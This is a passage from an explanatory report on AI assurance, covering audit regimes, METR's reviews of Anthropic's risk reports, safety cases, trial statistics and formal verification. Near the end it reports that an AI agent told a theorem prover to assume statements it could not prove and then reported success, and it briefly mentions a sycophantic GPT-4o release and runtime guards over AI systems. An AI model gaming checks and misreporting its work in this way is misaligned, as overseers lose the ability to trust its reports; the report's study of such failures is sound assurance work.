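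The UK has concentrated on the assessors. Its technology department, DSIT, published the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* in September 2025, under the previous government. The roadmap lists four challenges for the assurance market: quality, skills, access to information and innovation. DSIT planned to bring together experts to draft a voluntary code of ethics and work on skills and information access, and to set up an £11 million innovation fund. These plans respond to a weakness in the industry. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025), a study of whether to professionalise the industry, found the field fragmented and its efforts largely ad hoc.

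The roadmap sets no criteria for AI systems and requires no company to undergo an audit. Better-trained assessors might still improve the criteria indirectly, because they can refuse to certify against a standard that makes no sense. In the Oxford trial, for example, a skilled assessor might have told a client that MedQA scores were poor evidence of how a model would perform with patients. But assessors need clients, and a client can usually find an assessor who will check only what it wants checked.

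### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's 2026 work on Anthropic is the best example of outside assessors disputing the substance of a developer's safety claims. In its published risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. An assessor can examine whether the evidence supports that argument, as well as whether the company followed its procedures.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) also published an updated review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as that review anticipated. The review apparently led to changes in the document, although no law required Anthropic to make any.

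The next dispute was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a recently updated threshold for automated AI research, one of the criteria by which the company judges its own models. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models covered had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

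*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's account of the review, reports what Anthropic said publicly and privately about the speed-up from AI. Publicly, Anthropic called the speed-up significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

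Someone who only compared that figure with 2 would have found the public statement accurate. METR also considered the uncertainty, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A separate METR study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much the uncertainty matters. According to Brinsa, most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before late 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. A difference of 0.03 is negligible compared with that range.

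METR had a lot of access for this work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of the material, which included training metrics, test scores for internal models, forecasts and interviews with staff. But METR depended heavily on Anthropic's records. Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

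Readers can't see most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that evidence was redacted and which conclusions depended on it, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgement about it.

An assessor's access and independence can also vary between reviews of the same report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but a company with a veto can block a review whose findings are unfavorable.

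These reviews involve only one assessor, METR, and one company, which chose to take part. Across the industry, safety claims still rest entirely on tests that companies produce or assessors that companies select, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). A developer with a weak safety argument would have good reason not to invite METR. The reviews also deal with catastrophic risk, so they provide little evidence about whether Claude is useful to paying customers.

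### Conditions for a useful audit

CDT has set out eight conditions for effective outside assessment. Its main worry is that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* adds that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know remain notoriously hard to build. It is also hard to predict how people will use or misuse an AI system, and experts disagree about which risks matter most.

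In earlier work for CDT, Bogen (2025) discussed both an assessor's independence and their freedom to choose what to investigate. The two don't always go together. Illinois gives its auditors substantial financial independence but a fixed list of requirements to check. METR could question Anthropic's whole argument, but needed the company's cooperation to see the evidence and, in at least one review, its consent to publish.

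*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes that assessments should examine outcomes as well as process, and that researchers should test whether the assessment method itself works. Hardly any AI audit regime has been tested for whether it works. One exception is New York City's, which did badly when outsiders looked for the audit reports.

The table compares who writes the criteria under each regime, what an assessor examines, and who can question the criteria.

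| Regime | Who writes the criteria | Evidence examined | Who can say the criteria are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | The city | Selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity | Nobody within the audit |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Legislators, standards bodies and the provider | Mostly the provider's own documents and tests, then data from use | The Commission, for standards; national authorities, if a compliant system proves dangerous |
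| ISO/IEC 42001 | An international committee and the company | Procedures, records and interviews | The certifier, if the company ignored the people affected |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Mostly the developer, on subjects the state lists | Published frameworks, model reports and incident reports | No outside auditor |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mostly the developer, on subjects the state lists | Unredacted records and internal controls | The auditor may comment, but can't fail a weak framework that the developer follows |
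| White House accord | The companies | Not yet settled | Nobody named in the published deadlines |
| UK roadmap | Nobody yet, for AI systems | None required | Better-trained assessors, if clients listen |
| METR's reviews | Anthropic writes the thresholds and the argument | Internal data, documents and interviews, depending on the review | METR, but it can't compel a change |

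## How can assurance test fitness for purpose?

To test fitness for purpose, an assessor must look for ways a system could meet its specification and still harm or fail people, and then gather evidence of what happens when people use it. Car and aircraft engineers have methods for the first task, because a vehicle can kill someone without any part breaking.

### Cars that crash without a fault

ISO 26262, first published in 2011, is the main international safety standard for a car's electrical and electronic systems. It deals with malfunctions, such as a damaged sensor that makes the car brake on an empty motorway. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the car will be in a situation where it could cause harm, and how easily the driver could keep control. A higher rating requires more rigorous design and testing.

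On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) lists how the car's software classified her. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds, it changed the classification to "other", back to a vehicle, then to a bicycle, an unknown object and a bicycle again. Because the classification kept changing, the software never determined where she was heading. Federal investigators attributed the crash mainly to the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone. They also found that the software's designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

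ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers harm from a function that works as designed, including harm from foreseeable misuse. The cause may be an inadequate specification, or sensors and software that do not perform well enough in some conditions. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether the scenarios are known and whether the car handles them safely.

| | The car handles it safely | The car doesn't |
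|---|---|---|
| Engineers know about it | A stationary car ahead in daylight | Low sun that blinds the camera |
| Engineers don't know about it | A parade float that the car would avoid anyway | A pedestrian whom another vehicle throws under the car |

Engineers start with the known unsafe scenarios. They find out what triggers the bad behaviour, then change the design or restrict where the car may drive until the remaining risk is acceptable. They might add a radar that works in low sun. They then search for unknown unsafe scenarios by driving on public roads, varying simulations at random and studying accidents. They can treat any they find in the same way as the known ones. The search continues after the car goes on sale.

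The method's weakness is that engineers can only estimate how many unsafe scenarios they haven't found, based on how often new ones turn up. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that difficult cases don't seem to become rarer as engineers consider more of them. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her under a driverless Cruise car, which dragged her several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any training data would have included such a case.

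How engineers sort scenarios also depends on what they count as unsafe. San Francisco reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews. A car that blocks an ambulance may do serious harm without touching anyone, but an engineer who thinks only about collisions would classify that scenario as safe.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

Aviation specialists have proposed basing the certification of civil aircraft in the United States on three "Overarching Properties" of the software. These separate conformance from two other things that engineers have to show.

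| Property | What engineers have to show |
|---|---|
| Intent | The specification is correct and complete with respect to the requirements |
| Correctness | The finished system is correct and complete with respect to the specification |
| Innocuity | Anything in the system that the requirements did not call for does no unacceptable harm |

Conformance to specification establishes the property of correctness, but not the property of intent. The software that pushed down the nose of the Boeing 737 MAX could have been correct, but it lacked intent because its specification kept the aircraft safe only if pilots reacted faster than they did. To show intent, engineers have to complete Zave and Jackson's deduction, in which the requirement follows from the specification together with facts about the environment.

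Innocuity concerns whatever a system contains beyond what was asked for. Engineers whose program needs only trigonometric functions may still install a whole mathematical library, and an AI product can include far more that it doesn't need. A company that builds its customer-support agent on a general-purpose language model also gets a system that can give medical advice and look for weaknesses in computer networks. Testing the agent on support tickets would reveal very little about those abilities. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, point out that such systems can be dangerous because of their capabilities, even when the AI makes no mistake.

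All three properties presuppose valid requirements, so an aircraft could have all three and still be wrong for the airline that bought it. Bloomfield and Rushby treat validating the requirements as an earlier task, and say that identifying assumptions about the environment is often the most difficult and fault-prone part of the whole engineering effort.

### A small safety case

In a safety case, a developer argues that its system meets a goal set by a regulator, in a stated use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced them in 1965. The developer has to defend its reasoning as well as the result, so an assessor can reject a weak argument even if the developer has kept every promise it made, which an auditor under the Illinois law can't do.

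A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and an argument that the evidence supports the claims. Suppose a clinic offers patients an app that asks about their symptoms and advises them how soon to seek care. A nurse reads every conversation in which the app advises somebody to stay at home. The clinic's main claim is that, for its adult patients, the app and the nurse together miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies. The clinic divides this claim into smaller ones.

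| Claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The app misses at most 1 in 100 emergencies | It missed 20 of 2,000 written emergencies | The written cases include every symptom, but patients leave some out |
| The nurse catches 49 in 50 of the app's mistakes | She caught 98 of 100 mistakes planted in test conversations | Every planted mistake was visible in the conversation |
| Only the clinic's adult patients use the app | Users need a clinic account | A parent may log in to ask about a child |

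The argument is that an emergency goes unnoticed only if the app and the nurse both miss it. That should happen in 1 in 5,000 emergencies (1/100 × 1/50), which is well within the limit.

The multiplication is valid only if the nurse catches the app's real mistakes as often as she caught the planted ones. Suppose that in half the emergencies the app misses, the patient never mentioned the decisive symptom. The nurse reads the same conversation, so she can't see it either. The clinic would then miss at least 1 in 200 emergencies, five times the limit. Bloomfield and Rushby object for the same reason to multiplying the failure rates of two supposedly independent systems, because some situations are hard for both, and no feasible test can establish that the failures are independent.

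The clinic could address this doubt by having the nurse phone patients and ask her own questions instead of relying on what they told the app. A conformance audit would be unlikely to lead to this change, since the app and the nurse both followed their instructions.

The case doesn't cover usefulness. If the app sent everyone to hospital, it would miss no emergencies, but it would be worthless to patients and a nuisance to the hospital. An assurance case uses the same structure for any important property, so it can include a second claim, such as that most people the app sends to hospital need to go.

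Some safety cases rely heavily on conformance. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the arguments that developers use, including one kind in which they infer safety from having followed recognised standards and guidelines. Such an argument may be a reasonable part of a case, but a case that contained little else would amount to a conformance audit and would be only as good as the standards.

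### Safety cases for AI

The clinic's patients depend on more than the model, though a developer could write a safety case for the model alone. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) propose a structure for a safety case that covers the whole system. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case considers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy. An integrated case connects the social, ethical and technical parts. A grounded case follows established safety practice, which includes paying attention to context and matching effort to risk. The proposal covers both narrow tools and frontier models.

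According to Lloyd's Register Foundation, BIG builds on three methods from the University of York. AMLAS covers the machine-learning component, SACE covers an autonomous system in a complex environment, and PRAISE covers ethics. In the clinic's case, AMLAS would deal with the model's accuracy, SACE with the app, patients and nurse together, and PRAISE with whether some patients bear more of the risk than others. A developer that used only AMLAS could show that its model was accurate without discovering that patients left things out.

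AI developers have mostly used safety cases for a narrower purpose. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as one way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Feakins and colleagues complain that later work has concentrated on the decision to deploy, and that developers argue a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. They write that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in a test. They also criticise one published safety case sketch for offering evidence for the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" without an argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

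The comparison with aircraft is limited because aeronautical engineers can explain why a wing holds, but AI developers can't yet explain most of what goes on inside a trained model. A record of careful training decisions is therefore weaker evidence than a record of careful wing design. The training record could still help an assessor, for example by showing that the developer trained the model on the same kind of problems the developer later used to test it.

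OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases into the company's process, with one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before its public release.

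OpenAI writes these cases and also decides whether they are good enough. Such a review is worth more if it sometimes stops a model's release. In September, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. That decision came before the November process, but it shows the company was willing to delay a release. Outsiders would need to see the reasoning in the cases to judge how strict OpenAI's standard is.

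### When a safety case becomes paperwork

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Escaped fuel had probably touched a very hot air duct. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the design, and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led an independent review, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

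He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Those who worked on it generally assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so they were documenting a conclusion they had already reached. BAE Systems handed over its part with about 40% of the hazards still open and about 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to the ministry. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without reading BAE Systems' reports. The 30-year record was also weaker evidence than it appeared, because the aircraft had carried air-to-air refuelling equipment for only part of that time.

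An auditor who checked whether the ministry had a safety case, an independent adviser and a list of hazards would therefore have found all three. Haddon-Cave recommended that safety cases be shorter, easier to understand and written in-house as far as possible. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that their writers would start by looking for danger. According to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry considered risk cases but rejected them.

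Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a similar worry about AI companies. He thinks writing safety cases would harm researchers' judgement and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. The Nimrod case supports both sides, because the method required people to look for hazards, but they had little motivation to find any. An assessor can look for signs of this problem by asking what the developer changed because of the safety case. If nothing changed, the writers may have started from the conclusion that the system was safe.

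### Recording where a number came from

A safety case can also mislead when a weak figure looks like a strong one. The clinic's claim that the app misses 1 in 100 emergencies is based on written cases, but a reader who sees only "99%" in a summary can't tell that. Shaw would store such figures in "credentials", which record the property, its value, how credible the value is and where it came from. Her example is latency, the delay before a system responds.

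| Property | Value | Credibility | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | At most 10 ms | 90% of the time | Requirement |
| Latency | A probability distribution | High | Prediction from a model |
| Latency | 8 ± 2 ms | High | Benchmark |
| Latency | 9 ± 5 ms | Low | Observation |
| Latency | Risky interactions | Medium | Human judgement |

A conventional test report might include only the benchmark, which appears to meet the 10 ms limit. The credential also includes the less favourable observation, with a warning that this observation is unreliable. It also records an expert's concern, which no single number could express, that latency may interact with something else.

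Whether the benchmark meets the requirement depends on what "±" means, which Shaw's short example doesn't specify. If 2 ms is the most the delay ever varies, the system always meets the limit. If it is one standard deviation of a normal distribution, the system meets the limit 84% of the time in the benchmark and 58% in observation, both below the required 90%.

If the clinic replaces its model, it can use the source field to find every figure that came from testing the old one and mark it as out of date. The credibility field is harder to use, because somebody has to decide what counts as "high", and a developer may rate its own figures too generously. Shaw would also like a "field guide" that compares assurance techniques by cost, coverage and the confidence they provide, so that engineers can work out how much confidence they can get within their budget. Nobody has written one yet, and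 she leaves the problem open.

### How much a clean trial proves

Trials with real users are the most direct evidence of fitness for purpose, but they are usually too small to rule out rare failures. Suppose a company runs 10,000 trial sessions with a chatbot and finds no serious failure. If the chance of failure in each session is *p*, the chance of a clean result in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

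(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 10,000 sessions without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%. A popular chatbot may have a billion sessions, and at that rate 300,000 of them would fail.

The calculation assumes that the company notices every failure. If it notices only some of them, the possible rate is higher.

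| Clean sessions | Share of failures that the company would notice | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in a billion sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | All | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | Half | 0.06% | 600,000 |
| 10,000 | One in ten | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 3 million | All | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

For medical advice, the lower rows for 10,000 sessions may be the realistic ones, because patients often can't tell that the advice was bad.

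The trial must also resemble real use. Suppose 5% of real sessions are in a language that nobody used in the trial, and the chatbot fails in 2% of those. A billion sessions would include a million failures in that language alone, even if the trial was perfectly accurate about everyone else. Running more trial sessions with the same kind of user wouldn't reveal the problem.

Self-driving cars need far larger trials. American drivers have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, according to Bloomfield and Rushby. By the rule of three, a self-driving car would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal accident to show that it was no worse. Herbert Diess, when he ran Volkswagen, said that even a tenfold improvement would be nowhere near enough for the public. To demonstrate a hundredfold improvement, the car would need to drive about 30 billion miles without a fatal accident.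 The public's expectations are part of the requirement, and they may be stricter than an engineer would choose.

### Releasing in stages

Aircraft have the same problem on a larger scale. A catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and a single aircraft would take around 115,000 years to fly that long. Bloomfield and Rushby explain how engineers can rely on fewer hours of operation. If engineers know only that a system has run for *n* hours without failing, the odds that it will run for another *n* are about even. But if they have good reasons to be 95% confident that the design has no dangerous faults, *n* hours without failure can support a prediction of about 10*n* more.

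That makes a staged release possible. A new aircraft type might fly 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing would be enough to start. The hours flown in the first year then support the prediction for a larger fleet in the second year, and so on.

AI developers can't assume that the factor of ten applies to their systems. The factor depends on understanding a design well enough to believe that the design is free of dangerous faults, and Bloomfield and Rushby think that machine-learning systems may not qualify. If each stage multiplied the total by ten, a developer could go from 10,000 sessions to a billion in five stages. If each stage could only double the total, the developer would need 17 stages, with only about even odds of avoiding a failure in each. Each new version of the model would also weaken the evidence from the previous one.

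AI developers expect some failures and use staged release to limit how many people are affected. This works if the developer decides beforehand what would make it stop the release, can detect when that happens, and can return to the previous version. OpenAI could restore the old version of GPT-4o within days when the new one turned out to be sycophantic. It would be harder to undo the effects of bad advice that somebody had already acted on, or to recall a model whose weights anyone could download.

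Incident reports are useful at every stage because they can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. One credible report shows that a failure can happen. But the number of reports is a poor measure of how often it happens, because that number depends on who notices the failure, who reports it and how many people use the product. A rise in reports could mean that reporting has become easier, as it did for medical devices.

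A developer can also check a system's behaviour while it runs. Bloomfield and Rushby favour "guards", separate components that step in when the main system is about to do something unsafe. For example, a drone may fly under the control of an AI system while ordinary navigation software keeps it inside a permitted area. Engineers can verify the navigation software by conventional methods, so they don't need to trust the AI to stay within the boundary.

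But a guard enforces only the rules someone wrote for it. Automatic emergency brakes are a simple guard for cars. The American Automobile Association tested them and found them somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at intersections. A guard is even harder to build for a chatbot, because nobody can write down exactly what a good answer is. Checking an answer usually takes another AI system, which may make some of the same mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby still urge regulators to focus on the deployed system and its setting, because they think attempts to make the model itself trustworthy typically provide little credible assurance.

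### Asking whether anyone wanted it

All this evidence comes after somebody has decided what to build. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* describes a method that starts earlier. An outside assessor interviews people in six roles, from the leaders who commissioned the system to the people it affects. The interviews cover every stage from the original idea to monitoring. The assessor also collects data, code and documents, then grades both the process and its outcomes as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading.

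Some of the criteria are directly about fitness for purpose. On one, a system gets the lowest grade for outcomes if the organisation's existing way of working is better in every relevant respect. A hiring tool could do well in New York City's bias audit and still get that grade. The assessor finishes with recommendations and an overall grade. One of the four possible overall grades is for organisations that didn't give enough access for an evaluation.

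The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University, tried the method on two real systems. One was a tool that tagged business documents for a large private company. They interviewed four employees, including a leader who attributed the project to the business's eagerness to show that it was doing something with AI. There was little evidence that the tool was feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users, and one designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". Users disliked the tool in testing, and the company never deployed it.

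The other system helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. The researchers interviewed seven people, including three who would use the system's output. One of them wanted concrete information about the model's downstream effects on people but had no way to get it. An auditor checking the agency's documents might have missed this unmet need unless a written requirement mentioned it.

The two trials show that interviews can uncover problems of purpose, but they tested only part of the method. The researchers collected no data on outcomes, such as the models' performance, so they didn't test the half of the grading that depends on such data. They also interviewed nobody who needed housing, and one user doubted that such people would understand the questions. Because the company had already abandoned the tagging tool, the researchers were explaining a known failure rather than predicting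 one.

Six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance also reviewed the method. Most considered it sound and thought experienced assessors could use it, though one found it less applicable to general-purpose AI. The researchers recommend that organisations with limited money get an outside assessment while they are still deciding whether to build a system, when changing plans is cheapest. But one expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with volunteering for third-party assurance, and the researchers worry that some that do volunteer will treat it as a formality.

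## Should a regime promise conformance, fitness for purpose or both?

A seller can promise that a product will match its description, that it will do a job, or both. When a seller promises both and the description is wrong, a court may have to decide who pays.

### The foundations at Robin Rigg

The UK Supreme Court's *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate & Renewables UK* (2017) ended a dispute over failed foundations at Robin Rigg, an offshore wind farm between England and Scotland. The energy company E.ON had hired a Danish contractor, MT Højgaard, to design and install foundations for 60 turbines. In its technical requirements, E.ON told the contractor to follow J101, an international standard for offshore turbines. One of J101's formulas contained a value that was wrong by a factor of about ten, so engineers who used it greatly overestimated the strength of their foundations. Shortly after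 completion, the grouted joints between the piles and the sections above them began to slip, and the repairs cost €26.25 million.

According to Keating Chambers' *Fitness for purpose*, MT Højgaard had followed the standard, and the trial judge found that it had not been negligent. But the technical requirements also included a promise that the design "shall ensure a lifetime of twenty years in every aspect", and the judge held the contractor liable for breaking it. The Court of Appeal disagreed. According to *MT Højgaard*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the court considered two paragraphs in a technical document "too slender a thread" to support such a heavy obligation when the industry regarded J101 as the normal standard.

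The Supreme Court unanimously restored the trial judge's decision. It found no conflict between the two promises, because the contract treated J101 as a minimum and made the contractor responsible for identifying where the design needed to be more rigorous. The court added that judges generally hold contractors to the result they promised, even if the customer specified or approved a design that could not achieve it. A contractor that promises only reasonable skill and care is not liable if it worked competently, but MT Højgaard had also promised a result.

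Somebody had to pay, and the contractor had agreed to deliver the result. The outcome still looks harsh, because J101 was itself meant to give foundations a twenty-year life and the contractor had reasonably relied on it. A company that bears this risk has a reason to question a formula, whereas an auditor would only check that the drawings follow it. Here, the promise of fitness determined who paid for the failure but did not prevent it. The error came to light in 2009, when J101's publisher reviewed the formula after foundations had slipped at another wind farm, in the Netherlands.

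American construction law often puts this risk on the customer. Under the US Supreme Court's 1918 decision in United States v. Spearin, an owner who makes a builder follow detailed plans bears the consequences if the plans are defective. At Robin Rigg, by contrast, the contractor was responsible for the design. By analogy, a hospital that dictates every rule an AI triage tool must follow has less reason to blame the developer for the results than a hospital that asks only for a tool that sorts patients safely.

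### What the law adds to the specification

A seller may promise fitness without mentioning it. The Uniform Commercial Code, whose rules on sales of goods nearly every American state has adopted, implies two warranties of fitness. Goods from a merchant must be fit for their ordinary purposes. They must also be fit for a buyer's particular purpose if the seller has reason to know that purpose and that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgement. The code's official commentary gives the example of shoes, which are normally for walking on ordinary ground, though a seller may know that a customer wants them for climbing mountains.

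A seller can usually disclaim both warranties in writing, and software companies routinely do. A buyer who supplies complete specifications normally loses the second warranty, because the buyer is relying on its own judgement instead of the seller's. Courts have also disagreed about whether the code covers software.

European consumers have more protection. Directive 2019/770, which has applied to digital content and services since 2022, sets two tests and calls both of them "conformity":

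- The subjective test is whether the product matches the contract, including any particular purpose that the consumer mentioned and the trader accepted.
- The objective test is whether the product is fit for the purposes for which people normally use products of the same type, and has the qualities that consumers can reasonably expect.

The directive uses "objective" and "subjective" in almost the reverse of Shewhart's sense, since he called physical measurements objective and human wants subjective. A trader can depart from the objective test only by telling the consumer about the specific shortcoming and getting the consumer's express and separate agreement. A general disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough. The directive also covers many services that consumers get in exchange for personal data instead of money, so it can apply to a free chatbot. It is less clear what people "normally"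 use a general-purpose chatbot for, since that can change within a year, as it did with personal advice from ChatGPT.

When a product injures somebody, product liability law applies as well. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software, including AI. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Compliance with rules affects the maker's legal position.

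| Situation | Effect on the maker |
|---|---|
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The court presumes that the product was defective, and the maker has to prove otherwise |
| The product met every mandatory safety rule | The court takes this into account but can still find a defect |
| A legal requirement itself caused the defect | The maker isn't liable |
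| Nobody could have discovered the defect, given scientific knowledge at the time | The maker isn't normally liable, though member states may limit this defence |

Breaking a rule therefore counts against a maker more than following it counts in the maker's favour. A voluntary standard would not normally qualify as a legal requirement, so a company that followed a standard like J101 could not rely on the third row if the standard contained a mistake. The directive covers only harm, so a customer whose AI tutor is safe but teaches badly would have no claim under it, though they might have one under Directive 2019/770.

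American courts similarly tend to treat compliance as relevant but not conclusive. The US Supreme Court made an exception in Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), holding that FDA's premarket approval of a medical device blocks most state-law claims that the device should have been safer. FDA examines a device's safety and effectiveness before approving it, so this protection is much easier to justify than it would be for a company that had passed only a check against its own documents.

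### Why a regime might promise only conformance

A regulator could still reasonably decide to leave fitness to the courts and have auditors check only conformance. Suppose a rule requires a medical app to display the emergency number in its next message after a user reports chest pain. Two auditors who run the same 500 conversations should count nearly the same number of failures. The developer can run the test before release and know whether the app will pass, and if an auditor fails it, the developer can appeal by pointing to the messages. If the rule required only that the app serve patients well, the developer would have to guess what each auditor thought that meant.

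Written criteria also help critics. Anyone can read New York City's formula for hiring tools and object that it ignores age and disability. If each auditor applied a private idea of fairness, applicants might never find out what it left out.

Crosby defined quality as conformance to requirements. If a requirement was wrong, he advised changing it officially and then conforming to the new one. This is good advice for a factory, because workers who quietly improvise make products unpredictable. But somebody first has to discover that the requirement is wrong, and checking more foundations against J101 would never have revealed the error in δ.

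### Guaranteed safe AI

Some AI researchers want to strengthen conformance until it amounts to a guarantee about the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of methods with three components. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

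In Zave and Jackson's terms, the world model is *K* and the safety specification is *R*. The verifier therefore has to show that the software leads to acceptable results in the modelled world, not just that it matches its design. For the 737 MAX, a verifier would have needed a model of how quickly pilots react, so Boeing's assumption would have been written down where others could dispute it.

Writing an assumption down doesn't make it true, however. If the world model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

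(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

After 1,000 steps, this is only 37% if *ε* is one in a thousand, but 99.9% if *ε* is one in a million. The guarantee depends heavily on *ε*, which people have to estimate from evidence about the world.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that formal verification moves the problem without solving it, because somebody still has to show that the world model is accurate. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified that bugs would not make the onboard software fail. But Mars missions have failed about half the time, and one analysis attributed only about 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of it.

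Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge much of this difficulty. They explain that proving a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a very detailed model of the world, and that people disagree about what counts as harm. A simpler proxy for harm might fail once a powerful system optimised against it. A later reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues that a world model can be deliberately cautious rather than exact, for example by stating only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. The reply also concedes that the approach is unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open. The approach better suits electrical grids and supply chains, which scientists understand well enough to model.

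Meanwhile, proofs about software have come to require much less human work. *ProofStudio* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries cannot crash, under stated assumptions and limits on the input. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify security software, including encryption and secure messaging. For one encryption scheme, six hours of human supervision replaced about six weeks of a junior developer's work. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving, based on a single comparison.

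A theorem prover confirmed all 49,280 statements it had to check about the software, but the software still had defects. In a program for secure connections, the agent had swapped two inputs when calculating the encryption keys. The proofs succeeded because nobody had specified the order of the inputs. The mistake appeared only when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with OpenSSH, a standard program written by other people. In another project, a human reviewer found that the agent had told the prover to assume some statements the agent couldn't prove, and had then reported success.

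Philipp concludes that the main human job is now to compare the specification with the standard it is supposed to express. Nora Ammann, who directs a British government research programme on these methods, reaches a similar conclusion in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), writing that as proofs multiply, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme originally hoped to build consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified gatekeepers. By May 2026, Ammann considered timely international agreement on this less likely and had shifted the programme's focus to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

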